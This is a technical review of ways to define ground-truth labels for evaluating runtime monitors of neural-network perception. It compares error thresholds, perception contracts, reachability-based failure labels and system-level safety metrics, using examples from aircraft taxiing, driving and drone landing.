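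The broad label counts a frame as positive if the detector misses any object. The narrow label requires a hazardous miss, meaning that the detector misses a stopped car within a region ahead of the vehicle. Neither label counts false detections. Even the narrow label is cautious, because in the scenario studied the system loses track of the car only after nine consecutive misses and crashes after five more.

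They reported the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost of five monitors. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the share of positive frames, which was between 40% and 47% under the broad label and between 0.4% and 0.6% under the narrow one. Under each label, this share should be identical for monitors tested on the same frames, but it varied, so the small differences between monitors are not reliable.

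The fuzzy monitor raised an alarm on about 3.2% of frames in both comparisons. Under the broad label, its safety gain was 0.0175 and its availability cost was 0.0145, so about 55% of its alarms were correct. Under the narrow label, its safety gain was zero and its availability cost was 0.032, so every alarm was false.

Salvi and colleagues correctly conclude that their monitor left about as much hazard as the others while reducing availability much less, but having no monitor would have left the same hazard without reducing availability. A neural-network monitor caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but it also needlessly rejected 77% of all frames. The comparison is weak because the test set contained only about 9 to 13 frames with a hazardous miss.

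### Objections to the error label

An evaluator has to redo the error labels whenever engineers retrain or replace the network. This usually takes little work, because the true answers stay the same and a computer can compare them with the new outputs. Finding the true answers takes more work, but the evaluator does that only once for each set of images.

The labels also need to change with the network, because a monitor that works for one network may not work for another. When Pham and colleagues replaced their network with SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model they had not trained for surgery, the failure rate at the 0.75 threshold rose from 6.9% to 51.2%. Entropy had been no better than chance on the original network, but on SAM2 it reached an AUROC of 0.988 and beat the monitor they had designed, a reversal that a fixed set of labels would have hidden.

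Jaeger and colleagues point out that some monitoring methods require changes to the classifier, which also change the errors the monitor has to detect. A method could get a higher AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes are easy to detect. They recommend using the same classifier for every monitor where possible, and otherwise using a metric that also accounts for the classifier's accuracy.

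A basic error label treats all errors the same, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic, while mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what the car does. An evaluator can count only errors that matter to the task, such as those in the area ahead of the car, as Yatbaz and colleagues do, or give serious errors more weight.

This reply only partly succeeds. Salvi and colleagues show that a narrower label can leave too few positives for a useful comparison. The evaluator also has to judge in advance which errors are dangerous, and that depends on how the rest of the system responds to them.

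**The true answer may be uncertain.** Human annotators miss objects and disagree about where a tumour ends. Keser and Knoll found frames where their monitor raised an alarm although the detector had found every annotated object. In some of these frames, the detector had also found distant vehicles or a bicycle that the annotators had left out. Keser and Knoll suggest that these alarms reveal gaps in the annotations, but the alarms would still be incorrect if the annotations were complete, because the detector had found the missing objects too.

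Missing annotations do more harm in other cases. If the detector also misses an unannotated object, the evaluator labels a wrong output as right. If the detector finds the object, a rule that penalises false boxes, such as Dario and colleagues' rule, labels a right output as wrong.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by having people recheck the cases where the monitor and the label disagree. They can also avoid error thresholds that are too small for the accuracy of their reference data. If the reference position of an aircraft were accurate to 0.2 metres and the error threshold were 0.5 metres, an evaluator could separately report frames with measured errors between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. Novelty labels avoid this uncertainty only because they don't record whether the output is right.

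**Even with error labels, testing only on images like those used in training can be misleading.** Dario and colleagues found that, on such images, their monitor of the network's internal values had almost the same safety gain as their novelty monitor (0.040 and 0.041), with less than half the availability cost (0.066 and 0.150). But under the strongest defocus blur, the internal-values monitor caught only about 21% of the wrong outputs, while the novelty monitor caught all of them by rejecting every image.

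Guérin and colleagues recommend adding novel inputs to the test set and labelling each by whether the network's output is correct. They say papers on error detection rarely do this. Dang and colleagues follow the recommendation, and Ferreira and colleagues would include every threat rated likely in a safety analysis. The evaluator then uses novelty to choose test cases but not to label them.

When a test mixes different conditions, a monitor can also score well by recognising image degradation, because a network usually fails more often on badly degraded images. Pham and colleagues checked for this by testing their monitor on degraded frames alone, where it had an AUROC of 0.946. When they separated those frames by severity, AUROC was between 0.807 and 0.861 at every level, so part of the higher overall figure came from telling heavily degraded frames from mildly degraded ones. *Foundation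 Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) reports a similar effect when evaluators combine scans from several hospitals, because a monitor can raise its score by telling the hospitals apart. Separate results for each condition or hospital show whether the monitor can also find the errors within them.

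## The view that positives are outputs beyond a contract's error bound

A perception contract replaces the error label's chosen threshold with one derived from the control loop. Engineers work out how much perception error the rest of the system can tolerate, and an output is positive if its error exceeds that bound.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, and Miao and colleagues define a contract as a map M. For each true state x, such as an aircraft's position and heading, M(x) is the set of outputs the contract allows. If h(x, e) is the perception output in state x and environment e (the light, the weather and so on), then

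label = 0 if h(x, e) is in M(x), and 1 if it is not

The simplest contract has a fixed error bound ε. If the true distance from the centreline is p, M(p) contains every estimate within ε of p, so a frame is positive when its estimate p̂ satisfies |p̂ − p| > ε.

A contract must meet two conditions. Conformance requires the perception output to be in M(x) for all states and environments the contract covers. Correctness requires the system to stay safe even if perception always returns the worst value in M(x). A network that conformed perfectly would never produce a positive, but real networks sometimes violate conformance, and the outputs that do so are labeled positive.

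### How a proof sets the bound

In a made-up example, an aircraft has to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Between one image and the next, its controller moves it back by half the estimated distance, so its next position is

p′ = p − 0.5 p̂

If v = p̂ − p is the perception error, this becomes p′ = 0.5p − 0.5v. Suppose the aircraft starts within the strip and the error never exceeds ε. Its next distance from the centreline is at most 0.75 + 0.5ε, which is at most 1.5 if ε is at most 1.5. The same argument applies to every later step, so the aircraft never leaves the strip. This makes the strip an invariant, which is a set of states that a system never leaves once inside it.

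With this controller, the error bound happens to equal half the strip's width, so if the aircraft had to stay within 0.5 metres of the centreline, the bound would be 0.5 metres.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, derived bounds in this way for a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane by camera. The network estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. They worked as follows:

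1. They defined the unsafe states as those more than 2 metres from the lane centre.
2. They chose an invariant for the proof, which was that a tracking error combining distance and heading must not grow from one step to the next.
3. They divided the states near the lane centre into cells, for example 0.3 metres wide and 3 degrees across. In each cell, they used linear regression to predict the network's estimate from the true values. This prediction is the centre of the allowed set.
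4. In each cell, an optimiser searched for the estimate nearest to that centre that would make the controller break the invariant. They set the allowed radius just below this distance.
5. They substituted the allowed sets for the network in the controller's code and used a program checker to confirm that the invariant held.

The third step allows for a consistent bias. If the network usually places the car 0.3 metres too far left, the allowed set moves left too. So if the bias in some cell were larger than the radius, a perfectly accurate estimate would lie outside the set and count as positive.

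Li and colleagues start from the network's errors instead. They fit the contract's centre and radius to sampled outputs so that a chosen share falls inside, then compute whether a system with such outputs would stay safe. If it might not, they split the set of starting states, drop lighting conditions in which the estimates are far off, and fit again. For a camera-based landing system, this took 12 rounds, and the final contract contained 92.4% of 40,000 sampled outputs.

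Taking labels from such a contract largely fixes the share of positives in advance, as the relative thresholds do in medical segmentation. This does little harm when comparing monitors on one network, but it makes the share of positives a poor guide to which of two networks is safer.

### Why the bound can depend on the state

In the made-up example, the fixed bound of 1.5 metres comes from the worst case, an aircraft at the edge of the strip. Elsewhere the controller can tolerate larger errors. The next position is within the strip whenever p̂ lies between 2p − 3 and 2p + 3, so this range is the largest M(p) that the proof allows. On the centreline, the estimate can be 3 metres off in either direction. At the right-hand edge, where p is 1.5, it can be 1.5 metres too low or 4.5 metres too high. The limit is larger for overestimates there because overestimating the distance only makes the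 aircraft turn back more sharply.

The bound also depends on the invariant. The engineers could instead have followed Hsieh and colleagues and required that the aircraft never move further from the centreline. The table gives the largest error that is safe in both directions under each requirement, for the same controller.

| True distance from centreline | Must stay within 1.5 m | Must never move further away |
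|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 3.0 m | 0 m |
| 0.2 m | 2.8 m | 0.2 m |
| 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |

Hsieh and colleagues found the pattern in the last column near the lane centre, where the allowed radius shrank towards zero and few of the network's outputs fell inside it. They regard this as a minor problem for the proof, because a car in those states is already centred and pointing the right way. It matters more for labels, since harmless errors in a well-centred car would produce many positives. An evaluator who takes a contract from a proof should check that its invariant is no stricter than the safety requirement.

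A bound can also vary because the network itself is less accurate in some states. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated car that has to climb a hill, with a network that reads its position from blurred images. They divided the positions into regions and recorded the largest error in each region on each of 1,500 runs. They then used conformal prediction, which sorts such values and picks one that a new run will stay below with a chosen probability. The bounds together hold for a whole run with 95% probability, provided new runs resemble the recorded ones.

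They fed these bounds into reachability analysis, which computes every state the car could reach. Tighter bounds give narrower ranges of predicted positions. With seven regions, the widths of these ranges over 90 steps added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method whose bounds varied with time. With only two regions, the total was about 9.5, which was worse than not dividing at all. The narrower ranges required more computation, at 256 hours against 48.

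### What a violation means

The proof shows that the system stays safe if every error is within the bound. If an error exceeds the bound, the proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe. For example, if an aircraft were on the centreline and its estimate were 2 metres off, the error would exceed the fixed bound of 1.5 metres, but the aircraft would move only 1 metre to the side.

Li and colleagues saw many contract violations without failures. They simulated 30 landings in the lighting conditions that their contract covered. About 410 of roughly 30,000 outputs violated the contract, but all 30 landings met the safety requirement. In a second case study, a drone flew through a series of gates. About 6.4% of its outputs violated the contract over 20 runs, and all 20 runs were safe. A monitor that raised an alarm on each of these violations would score perfectly under the contract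 label, though none of the runs needed an intervention.

These were small samples from conditions that the analysis had kept. In the conditions it had removed, 8 of 10 landings and 19 of 20 drone runs broke the requirement.

In the same experiments, the share of positives depended strongly on where the test cases came from. For the landing system, it was 7.6% in the data used to build the contract and 1.4% in the simulated landings. For the drone, it was 27.6% and 6.4%. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share of outputs inside a contract as the probability that the system is safe, because the test cases may not be distributed like the states and environments the system will encounter.

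Miao and colleagues provide some evidence that violations and failures go together. Since a running system does not know its true state, they turn the contract round and use its preimage,

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}

which is the set of true states that could have produced output y. With a fixed bound of 1.5 metres, an estimate of 0.4 metres means that the aircraft is somewhere between −1.1 and 1.9 metres. Their system picks the most dangerous state in the set and steers as if that were the true one.

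They tested this on a simulated car that follows another vehicle, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. Uncorrected perception led to a crash or a lane departure in 45 of them, and the correction made 33 of those safe. The logs of the other 12 contained true states outside the preimage, which means the contract had failed. But the true state was also outside the preimage in 8.8% of their separate test data, and they do not report how often this happened in the 33 successful cases. The result is consistent with the theory but does not show how likely a violation is to cause a failure, which labels taken from simulated system failures address directly.

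Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, also learned a set that should contain the true value, and used it to land a quadcopter safely where a controller without it failed. An evaluator can use such a set to label outputs, because an output violates a contract exactly when the true state is outside the output's preimage. But a monitor built on the preimage raises an alarm when any state in the preimage is dangerous, on the assumption that the preimage contains the true state. It therefore cannot detect violations, so contract labels would be the wrong test for it.

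A safety proof also has assumptions unrelated to perception. If ice made an aircraft turn more slowly than the engineers had assumed, the proof would fail even on frames where the position estimate was perfect. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) splits a proof's assumptions into parts that separate monitors can check, because one monitor for all of them is hard to build. It also gives conditions for bounding the chance that a system is safe when its assumptions have failed. Without such a bound, a contract violation does not indicate how likely the system is to be unsafe.

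How long a violation matters depends on the type of proof. The guarantee of Geng and colleagues requires every error in a run to be within its bound. One violation therefore voids the guarantee for the rest of the run, even if later errors are small, so the natural test case is a whole run. A proof based on an invariant covers each step separately, so it applies again as soon as the error is within the bound, provided the aircraft is still inside the strip. That makes it reasonable to label frames individually.

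### One set of frames, two bounds

The choice of bound can change which monitor looks better. In this made-up example, two monitors score the same six frames from the same network.

| Frame | Error | Score from monitor A | Score from monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 m | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 m | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 m | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2.4 m | 0.7 | 0.9 |

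If the aircraft has to stay within 0.5 metres of the centreline, the bound is 0.5 metres and frames 3 to 6 are positive. That gives eight positive-negative pairs. Monitor A scores the positive higher in all eight, for an AUROC of 1.00. Monitor B does so in six, for an AUROC of 0.75, because it scores frame 2 higher than frames 3 and 4.

If the strip extends 1.5 metres to each side, only frames 5 and 6 are positive, which again gives eight pairs. Monitor A now gets four right, for an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Monitor B gets all eight right, for an AUROC of 1.00.

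Monitor A separates small errors from the rest well but does not distinguish moderate errors from large ones, while monitor B detects large errors but is unreliable on small ones. As the bound increases, monitor B soon overtakes monitor A, and at 0.8 metres its AUROC is already 0.89 against 0.78. An AUROC under a contract label therefore means little unless the paper also gives the bound and the controller for which that bound was calculated. Engineers who retune the controller have to derive the bound again, and a different monitor may then perform better even though the network has not changed.

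### Errors close to the bound

Outside a simulator, uncertainty in the reference position makes labels near a contract's bound unreliable, just as it does near an error threshold. Hsieh and colleagues suggest labelling real images using a more accurate sensor such as GPS, but that sensor also has errors.

A few frames with uncertain labels can change the result. Suppose the reference for the six frames is accurate to 0.15 metres. With a bound of 0.5 metres, only frame 2 is in doubt, since its measured error of 0.4 metres could be as high as 0.55. If it is positive, monitor B's AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1.00 and monitor A no longer leads. With a bound of 1.5 metres, only frame 5 is in doubt. If it is negative, monitor A's AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.60. An evaluator can report the lowest and highest AUROC that the uncertain labels permit, which is more informative than dropping those frames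 without saying so. Dropping them also makes the test easier, because errors near the bound are usually the hardest for a monitor to classify.

Reference error matters more when the bound depends on the state, because the evaluator uses the reference both to look up the bound and to measure the error. In the halving controller example, the limits of M(p) are 2p − 3 and 2p + 3. If p is uncertain by 0.2 metres, each limit is uncertain by 0.4.

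### Several outputs at once

Most perception systems estimate more than one quantity, so the evaluator must decide how to combine the errors. Hsieh and colleagues use a ball as the error bound, which means adding the squares of the distance and heading errors. The sum depends on the units, since a heading error of 3 degrees adds 9 in degrees but about 0.003 in radians. For part of their analysis, Geng and colleagues use the largest error in any output, which also requires comparable units.

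Neither shape necessarily matches how the controller uses the estimates. Gupta and colleagues' taxiing controller turns at a rate that depends only on 0.74 p̂ + 0.44 θ̂. If p̂ is 2.2 metres too high and θ̂ is 3.7 degrees too low, the errors cancel and the aircraft steers as it would with perfect perception. If both estimates are too high by those amounts, the errors add. A ball centred on the true values gives these two frames the same label.

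A contract can have any shape, so engineers could define M(x) by the steering command that an estimate produces. The label would then reflect the effect on control more closely. However, two large errors that cancel in the steering command would not count as a positive, which might matter if another part of the aircraft uses the heading estimate on its own. Separate limits for each output avoid this, but they produce more positives.

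### Violations that last only a moment

A vehicle has inertia, so it may not matter if an estimate is badly wrong for a tenth of a second. An evaluator can write this tolerance into the label with Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a software tool that checks such requirements live or on recordings. STL's operators include "once" (at some time within a past interval) and "historically" (at all times within a past interval), as well as their future counterparts, "finally" and "globally".

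Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, the bound is 1.5 metres, and the errors in eight consecutive frames are 1.2, 1.8, 1.9, 1.3, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 metres. A frame-by-frame label marks six of them as positive. A tolerant label might mark a frame as positive only if the error has been above 1.5 metres throughout the last 0.2 seconds, that is, for three frames in a row. The violation in frames 2 and 3 is then too brief to count, and the first positive is frame 7.

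Because of the delay, an alarm at frame 5, where the long violation begins, would count as false. An evaluator working from a recording can avoid this by looking ahead and marking a frame as positive if the error stays above the bound for the next 0.2 seconds, which makes frame 5 positive. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain that a live monitor has to use the past operators or wait, because future frames are not yet available.

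The length of the tolerance needs a justification, just as the bound does. Suppose that, with the halving controller, the paved surface extends 2 metres to each side of the centreline, half a metre beyond the strip. A single error of 2.4 metres can carry the aircraft from the edge of the strip to at most 1.95 metres from the centreline, which is still on the pavement, but two in a row can carry it to about 2.18 metres. One violation of this size is therefore tolerable, as long as at least three frames within the bound follow before the next. The three-frame rule above would be too lenient, because it would label a two-frame violation negative even though it could put the aircraft on the grass.

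### The alert limit in satellite navigation

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A satellite receiver estimates an aircraft's position, and each type of operation has an alert limit, the largest position error that is safe. The event to avoid is a position error beyond the limit with no alarm, known as hazardous misleading information. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, apply the same approach to a camera that locates an aircraft from points on the runway. With x̂ as the estimate, x* as the true value and ℓ as the alert limit, they require a very low value for

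P(|x̂ − x*| > ℓ and no alarm)

If the alert limit is the contract's fixed bound, this event is a false negative, and its probability corresponds to the residual hazard. That probability depends on the perception model as well as the monitor. A network whose error almost never exceeds the limit could meet the requirement with a much weaker monitor than a poor network would need. The detection rate does not reflect how often the error exceeds the limit, because it counts only the frames where it does.

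The aircraft cannot measure its error in flight, so it computes a protection level, an upper bound on the error that holds with a specified probability even if a fault has gone undetected. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system is flagged as unavailable and the crew or autopilot relies on other instruments.

Bruvik and colleagues calculate the protection level by adding two parts. The first is an allowance for ordinary noise in the network's predicted points. The second covers a point that is badly wrong, such as a misidentified runway corner. For each point, they find the direction of error that moves the position estimate most while disturbing the fit between the points and the runway least. They then calculate how large an error in that direction could be before the consistency check of Valentin and colleagues would almost certainly catch it, and use the worst resulting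 position error as the second part.

In their simulation, an aircraft 1 kilometre from the runway had a protection level of more than 400 metres along the track when the network used only the four runway corners. With 20 points, the protection level fell to about 32 metres. The estimates in the first case were sound, but four corners leave too little spare information to rule out a large hidden error. If the system declared itself unavailable for this reason, the alarm would usually count as false under a contract label, because the actual error would probably be well within the limit. The alarm reduces availability, but it correctly indicates that the evidence is weak. Evaluators could count such alarms separately from those triggered by a failed consistency check.

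They compute a separate level for each of three position and three orientation axes, which avoids mixing metres and degrees. The levels across the track and in height were roughly a tenth of the level along the track.

Decades of monitoring show how often satellites fail, but no such record exists for neural networks that mark runway corners, which weakens the comparison between the two. Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each point fails independently once in 10,000 images and left measuring the true rate to future work. They also set the acceptable probability of hazardous misleading information at 1 in 100,000. An evaluator would need about 300,000 independent frames with no such event to support that figure with 95% confidence, far more than most test sets for perception monitors contain.

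### The size of the error

Zenk and colleagues' objection to thresholds in medical segmentation also applies to contract labels. With a bound of 1.5 metres, errors of 1.6 and 24 metres get the same label.

The objection is weaker here for errors within the bound, because the proof covers an error of 1.4 metres as fully as one of 0.2 metres, so treating them alike is deliberate. This defence fails for errors beyond the bound. The proof covers neither an error of 1.6 metres nor one of 24 metres, yet the larger error is much more likely to take the aircraft off the pavement.

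Besides a verdict on whether a signal satisfies a requirement, STL gives a robustness value, which measures how far the signal is from violating the requirement or by how much it has violated it. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate this with a signal that must stay at or below 1.1. One recording that satisfies the requirement has a robustness of +0.048, and one that violates it has −0.198.

For a fixed bound, the robustness of a frame is ε minus the error, so it ranks frames as the error does. Robustness is more informative when the bound depends on the state. With the halving controller and the requirement to stay within 1.5 metres, an error of 1.6 metres on the centreline has a margin of 1.4 metres, while an error of 1.4 metres at the edge of the strip can have a margin of only 0.1 metres. The smaller error is then closer to a violation, which neither the raw error nor the binary label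 shows.

Metrics for continuous error can use these margins directly. AUROC and the detection rate need a binary label, but an evaluator can still publish the margins beside it, since assigning the label already requires both the error and the bound.

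## The view that positives are inputs that lead the system to fail

Error labels and contract labels both depend on how far a perception output is from the truth. A closed-loop label depends on where the whole system ends up. Gupta and colleagues define it for the taxiing aircraft as follows. Suppose the aircraft starts in state x (its position and heading) and steers by its own camera, and let ζₓ(τ) be its state τ seconds later. Let F be the set of failure states, here those off the runway, and let T be the time horizon, the number of seconds the evaluator looks ahead. The backward reachable tube is the set of all starting states that lead to failure within that time:

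V = {x : ζₓ(τ) is in F for some τ from 0 to T}

An image taken from state x then has the label

label = 1 if x is in V, and 0 if it is not

The perception error does not appear in this definition. It matters only through its effect on the aircraft's path.

### Computing the tube

The obvious way to find the tube is to simulate a run from every starting state. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, estimated that this would take about 67 days for the taxiing aircraft. Their own method took about 6.5 hours:

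1. They laid a grid over the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading, with 101 points in each dimension.
2. At each of the roughly one million grid points, they rendered an image in a flight simulator, ran the network on it and recorded the turn that the controller would command.
3. They gave each state a starting value, which was its distance from the nearest failure state, with a minus sign if the aircraft was already off the runway.
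4. They worked backward in time to find the lowest value that the aircraft would reach on its way from each state. A state is in the tube if that value is zero or less.

The method saves time because a run from one state passes through others, so most of the calculation can be reused.

Gupta and colleagues computed tubes for 12 conditions, combining three runways, two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and clear or overcast skies. They looked 8 seconds ahead, during which the aircraft travels 40 metres. They drew 20,000 random states from each condition and rendered an image for each state. They then used the resulting 240,000 automatically labelled images to train a classifier that serves as the monitor.

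They tested it at 5 pm, a time of day absent from its training data, on the three training runways and at two new airports. Its recall was between 90.3% and 97.4%, and its accuracy between 89.7% and 98.2%. For one test case on one of the training runways, the tube filled about a quarter of the state space. If a quarter of the test images there were positive, the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of between 1% and 3%.

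The classifier learned to flag images taken close to the runway's edge and images with certain painted markings. Most of its mistakes came from states near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have opposite labels.

### Large errors that do no harm, and small ones that do

Gupta and colleagues used the tube to argue against error labels. On a map of starting states for one environment, they compared the tube with the area where the network's error exceeded a threshold. The two did not match. For example, the aircraft stayed on the runway from one state with a large error but ran off it from another with a small error. Changing the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 did not remove the mismatches.

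They also trained a monitor on the error labels. They state that it had the same faults, but omit its results, including recall and accuracy, "for brevity". Their claim to outperform error-based detection is therefore based on the map. Even with those figures, the comparison would favour their monitor, because they trained it on the kind of label used to test it. A fairer test would give both monitors the same fallback and count how many runs each saves.

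*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, the 2024 extension of this work, omits the same results. It adds a neural network that approximates the tube for several times of day and cloud conditions at once, with a 10-second horizon. It also uses conformal prediction to choose the monitor's threshold. The researchers set the threshold on held-out positives so that at least 99.5% of new positives should raise an alarm, provided they come from the same distribution.

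The test images did not, because they showed evening scenes and two of the five runways were new. Compared with an ordinary threshold, average recall rose from 98.0% to 99.2%, slightly below the target, and average accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8%. At San Francisco, one of the new airports, accuracy fell from 82–85% to 70–72%.

Another result in the extension helps explain why the size of a single error can be misleading. In one version of the fallback, the aircraft steers by a simulated GPS signal whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The signal has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in both position and heading. If the error thresholds use the same units, an error label would mark most of these estimates as wrong, yet the fallback made the tube much smaller. This is probably because the noise is independent from one frame to the next, so the errors tend to cancel. By contrast,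 a network that mistakes a painted line for the centreline makes the same error frame after frame.

### Whether the argument also defeats contracts

If an aircraft runs off the runway after a frame with a small error, that counts against a threshold someone simply picked, but not against a bound derived from a valid proof. In that case, either the threshold was looser than a proof would allow, a later error was larger, or no proof covered the starting state.

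*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) derived such bounds for the same taxiing controller. It assumed that the errors always take the worst values within the bounds, and computed the resulting tube. It then widened the bounds to cover more and more of the network's errors on test images. An aircraft that started on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, was safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of those errors.

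When the bounds covered 99.7%, the proof failed for this controller but held for others with different gains. An evaluator who took labels from these bounds would therefore have to specify the controller and the starting state.

The objection that large errors can be harmless is stronger, because it also applies to contracts. Closed-loop labeling would have marked every contract violation in Li and colleagues' safe simulated landings as negative.

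### A dangerous position or a bad estimate

Suppose an aircraft is half a metre from the edge of the runway and heading toward it. The aircraft will run off the runway even if its camera-based position estimate is perfect. The closed-loop label is therefore positive, although there is no perception error. An alarm would still be useful if the fallback were braking, but not if it were switching to GPS.

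Chakraborty and Bansal separated the two causes by computing a second tube, for an aircraft whose estimates are always correct. This ideal tube lies entirely inside the actual one. In the rest of the actual tube, the aircraft fails only because of its perception. Gupta and colleagues label the whole actual tube positive, so a monitor can achieve part of its recall just by detecting the edge of the runway. An evaluator could report recall separately for the ideal tube and for the rest of the actual tube. The ideal tube takes little computation because it requires no images.

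Most of the failures due to perception began near the edges of the runway, where less of it was in the camera's view. A few happened because the network mistook a painted strip at the side for the centreline. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the strip with a patch the colour of the runway, the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting state. It also taxied safely from that state at night, when the strip was too dark to be mistaken for the centreline.

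*MoDitector* (2025) applied the same idea to cars. It reran simulated driving failures that it had attributed to one module, replacing that module's outputs with perfect ones from its first error onward. This prevented 89.2% of the failures attributed to perception. In the remaining cases, either something else had contributed to the failure or correct perception came too late to prevent it.

### What else the label depends on

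Changing the time horizon alone can change a label. In a made-up example, an aircraft is 9.1 metres from the centreline of a runway that extends 10 metres to each side, and is drifting outward at 0.1 metres per second. It will leave the runway after 9 seconds, so the image is negative with the 2023 study's 8-second horizon and positive with the extension's 10-second horizon.

The label also depends on how the system responds. *OnCue* (2026) covers driving tests in which a hidden road user comes into view, and its labels record whether the car could still avoid a collision after that moment. In 484 tests, the car could avoid a collision by reacting immediately. It could still do so in 412 of them (85.1%) with a delay of 0.3 seconds and in 378 (78.1%) with 0.5 seconds. Gentler braking had less effect, changing 18 of 644 labels.

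Retraining the network changes the labels as well. In the extension, retraining the taxiing network on images from its own failures shrank the tube by 20%. An evaluator then has to run the new network on the images again and recompute the tube, which takes far more work than updating error labels. All these labels also depend on the simulator's images and aircraft model being close enough to reality. Real recordings can supply error labels, but collecting failure labels the same way would be unsafe because it would mean letting a real aircraft run off the runway from thousands of starting states.

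A positive closed-loop label also does not mean that an alarm would help. In the extension, the fallback that slows the aircraft reduced the tube from 25.75% of the state space to 14.83%, so more than half of the failing states still failed, even though the monitor's average recall was 99.2%. The fallback is probably much of the reason, because it slows the aircraft by only 0.01 metres per second for each alarm. At 25 images a second, an aircraft travelling at 5 metres per second would need 20 seconds of continuous alarms to stop. Some of the improvement may also come from the 10-second horizon, since a slower aircraft may simply leave the runway after it ends.

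### Comparing the system with and without the monitor

An evaluator can avoid labelling individual frames by measuring how much the monitor changes what happens. This is the general form of the three metrics of Guerin and colleagues, which the first section gave in the version that only counts cases. Let f be the perception model, m the monitor and f* a perfect perception model. The safety return S adds up a safety score over the rest of a run, and the mission return M does the same for progress on the task. With E as the average over the situations that the system meets,

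- safety gain = E[S(f with m) − S(f)]
- residual hazard = E[S(f*) − S(f with m)]
- availability cost = E[M(f) − M(f with m)]

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to E[S(f*) − S(f)], the hazard due to imperfect perception, which does not depend on the monitor. An accident that would happen even with perfect perception does not count toward this total. An alarm that comes too late to change the outcome adds nothing to safety gain, and an alarm that makes the outcome worse reduces it.

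These definitions assume that perfect perception makes the system as safe as it can be. This assumption is false for the aircraft at the runway's edge if braking would save it and steering would not. The evaluator also has to know or estimate how each situation would turn out with the monitor, without it, and with perfect perception, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

Guerin and colleagues compared this approach with error labels in two cases. The table's last column is the safety gain divided by the sum of the safety gain and the residual hazard.

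| Case | Evaluated by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Error labels | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Pedestrian | Effect on the system | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
| Drone | Error labels | 0.805 | 0.195 | not used | 81% |
| Drone | Effect on the system | 0.108 | 0.212 | not used | 34% |

In the pedestrian case, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars as a simulated car drives down a street. The car brakes if its detector finds a person in the area ahead. The monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if a detection appears too suddenly to be plausible. The researchers ran the scene 53 times, with faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise in the images. Without the monitor, about 15% of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of those accidents, but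 this figure is rough because it means only about four out of eight.

The availability loss of 0.800 depends heavily on the assumption that the car never sets off again after an emergency stop. Each run lasts 220 frames, so a single false alarm at frame 44 makes the car unavailable for the remaining 80% of the run. If the car could drive on after a few seconds, the loss would be much smaller. The figure of 0.065 from error labels is too low because each false alarm is counted as the loss of only one frame.

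In the drone case, the system chooses where to make an emergency landing. A network labels the parts of an image of the ground as roads, buildings, trees and so on, and the system looks for circular areas without roads or buildings. The monitor re-examines these candidates at higher resolution and rejects any that seem to contain a road or building. If none is left, the drone opens a parachute where it is. Guerin and colleagues used 420 images, most of them altered, and scored the ground where the drone would have landed with and without the monitor.

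The safety gains of 0.805 and 0.108 are on different scales, since the total hazard is 1.000 under error labels and 0.320 when measured by the effect on the system. It is fairer to compare the share of the hazard removed, which is 81% in the first case and 34% in the second. The difference is still large because rejecting a good landing area can leave the drone with nowhere safe to go. The evaluation with error labels did not count this harm because it ignored false alarms, on the grounds that availability does not matter in an emergency.

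### Labels on the time before a crash

A simpler way to label by failure is to record runs and mark the frames that came before each crash. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) does this for simulated cars whose networks turn camera images directly into steering angles. The paper labels by failure because a steering angle is hard to call right or wrong by itself. For example, the best angle for a bend depends on the car's speed, and a small deviation may not matter.

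They counted collisions and departures from the road as failures. Suppose a car crashes at frame 200, with about ten frames a second. Their rules divide the recording as follows:

- Frames 120 to 149 form a positive window, and an alarm here counts as a detection.
- Frames 150 to 199 are a reaction period of more than four seconds, and an alarm that first comes here is too late to count.
- Frames 201 to 260 are left out while the car recovers.

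The frames before the positive window form negative windows of 30 frames each. Unlike the tube, this scheme gives no credit for an alarm in the last seconds before a crash. It also needs only recordings that contain failures, not a model of the vehicle.

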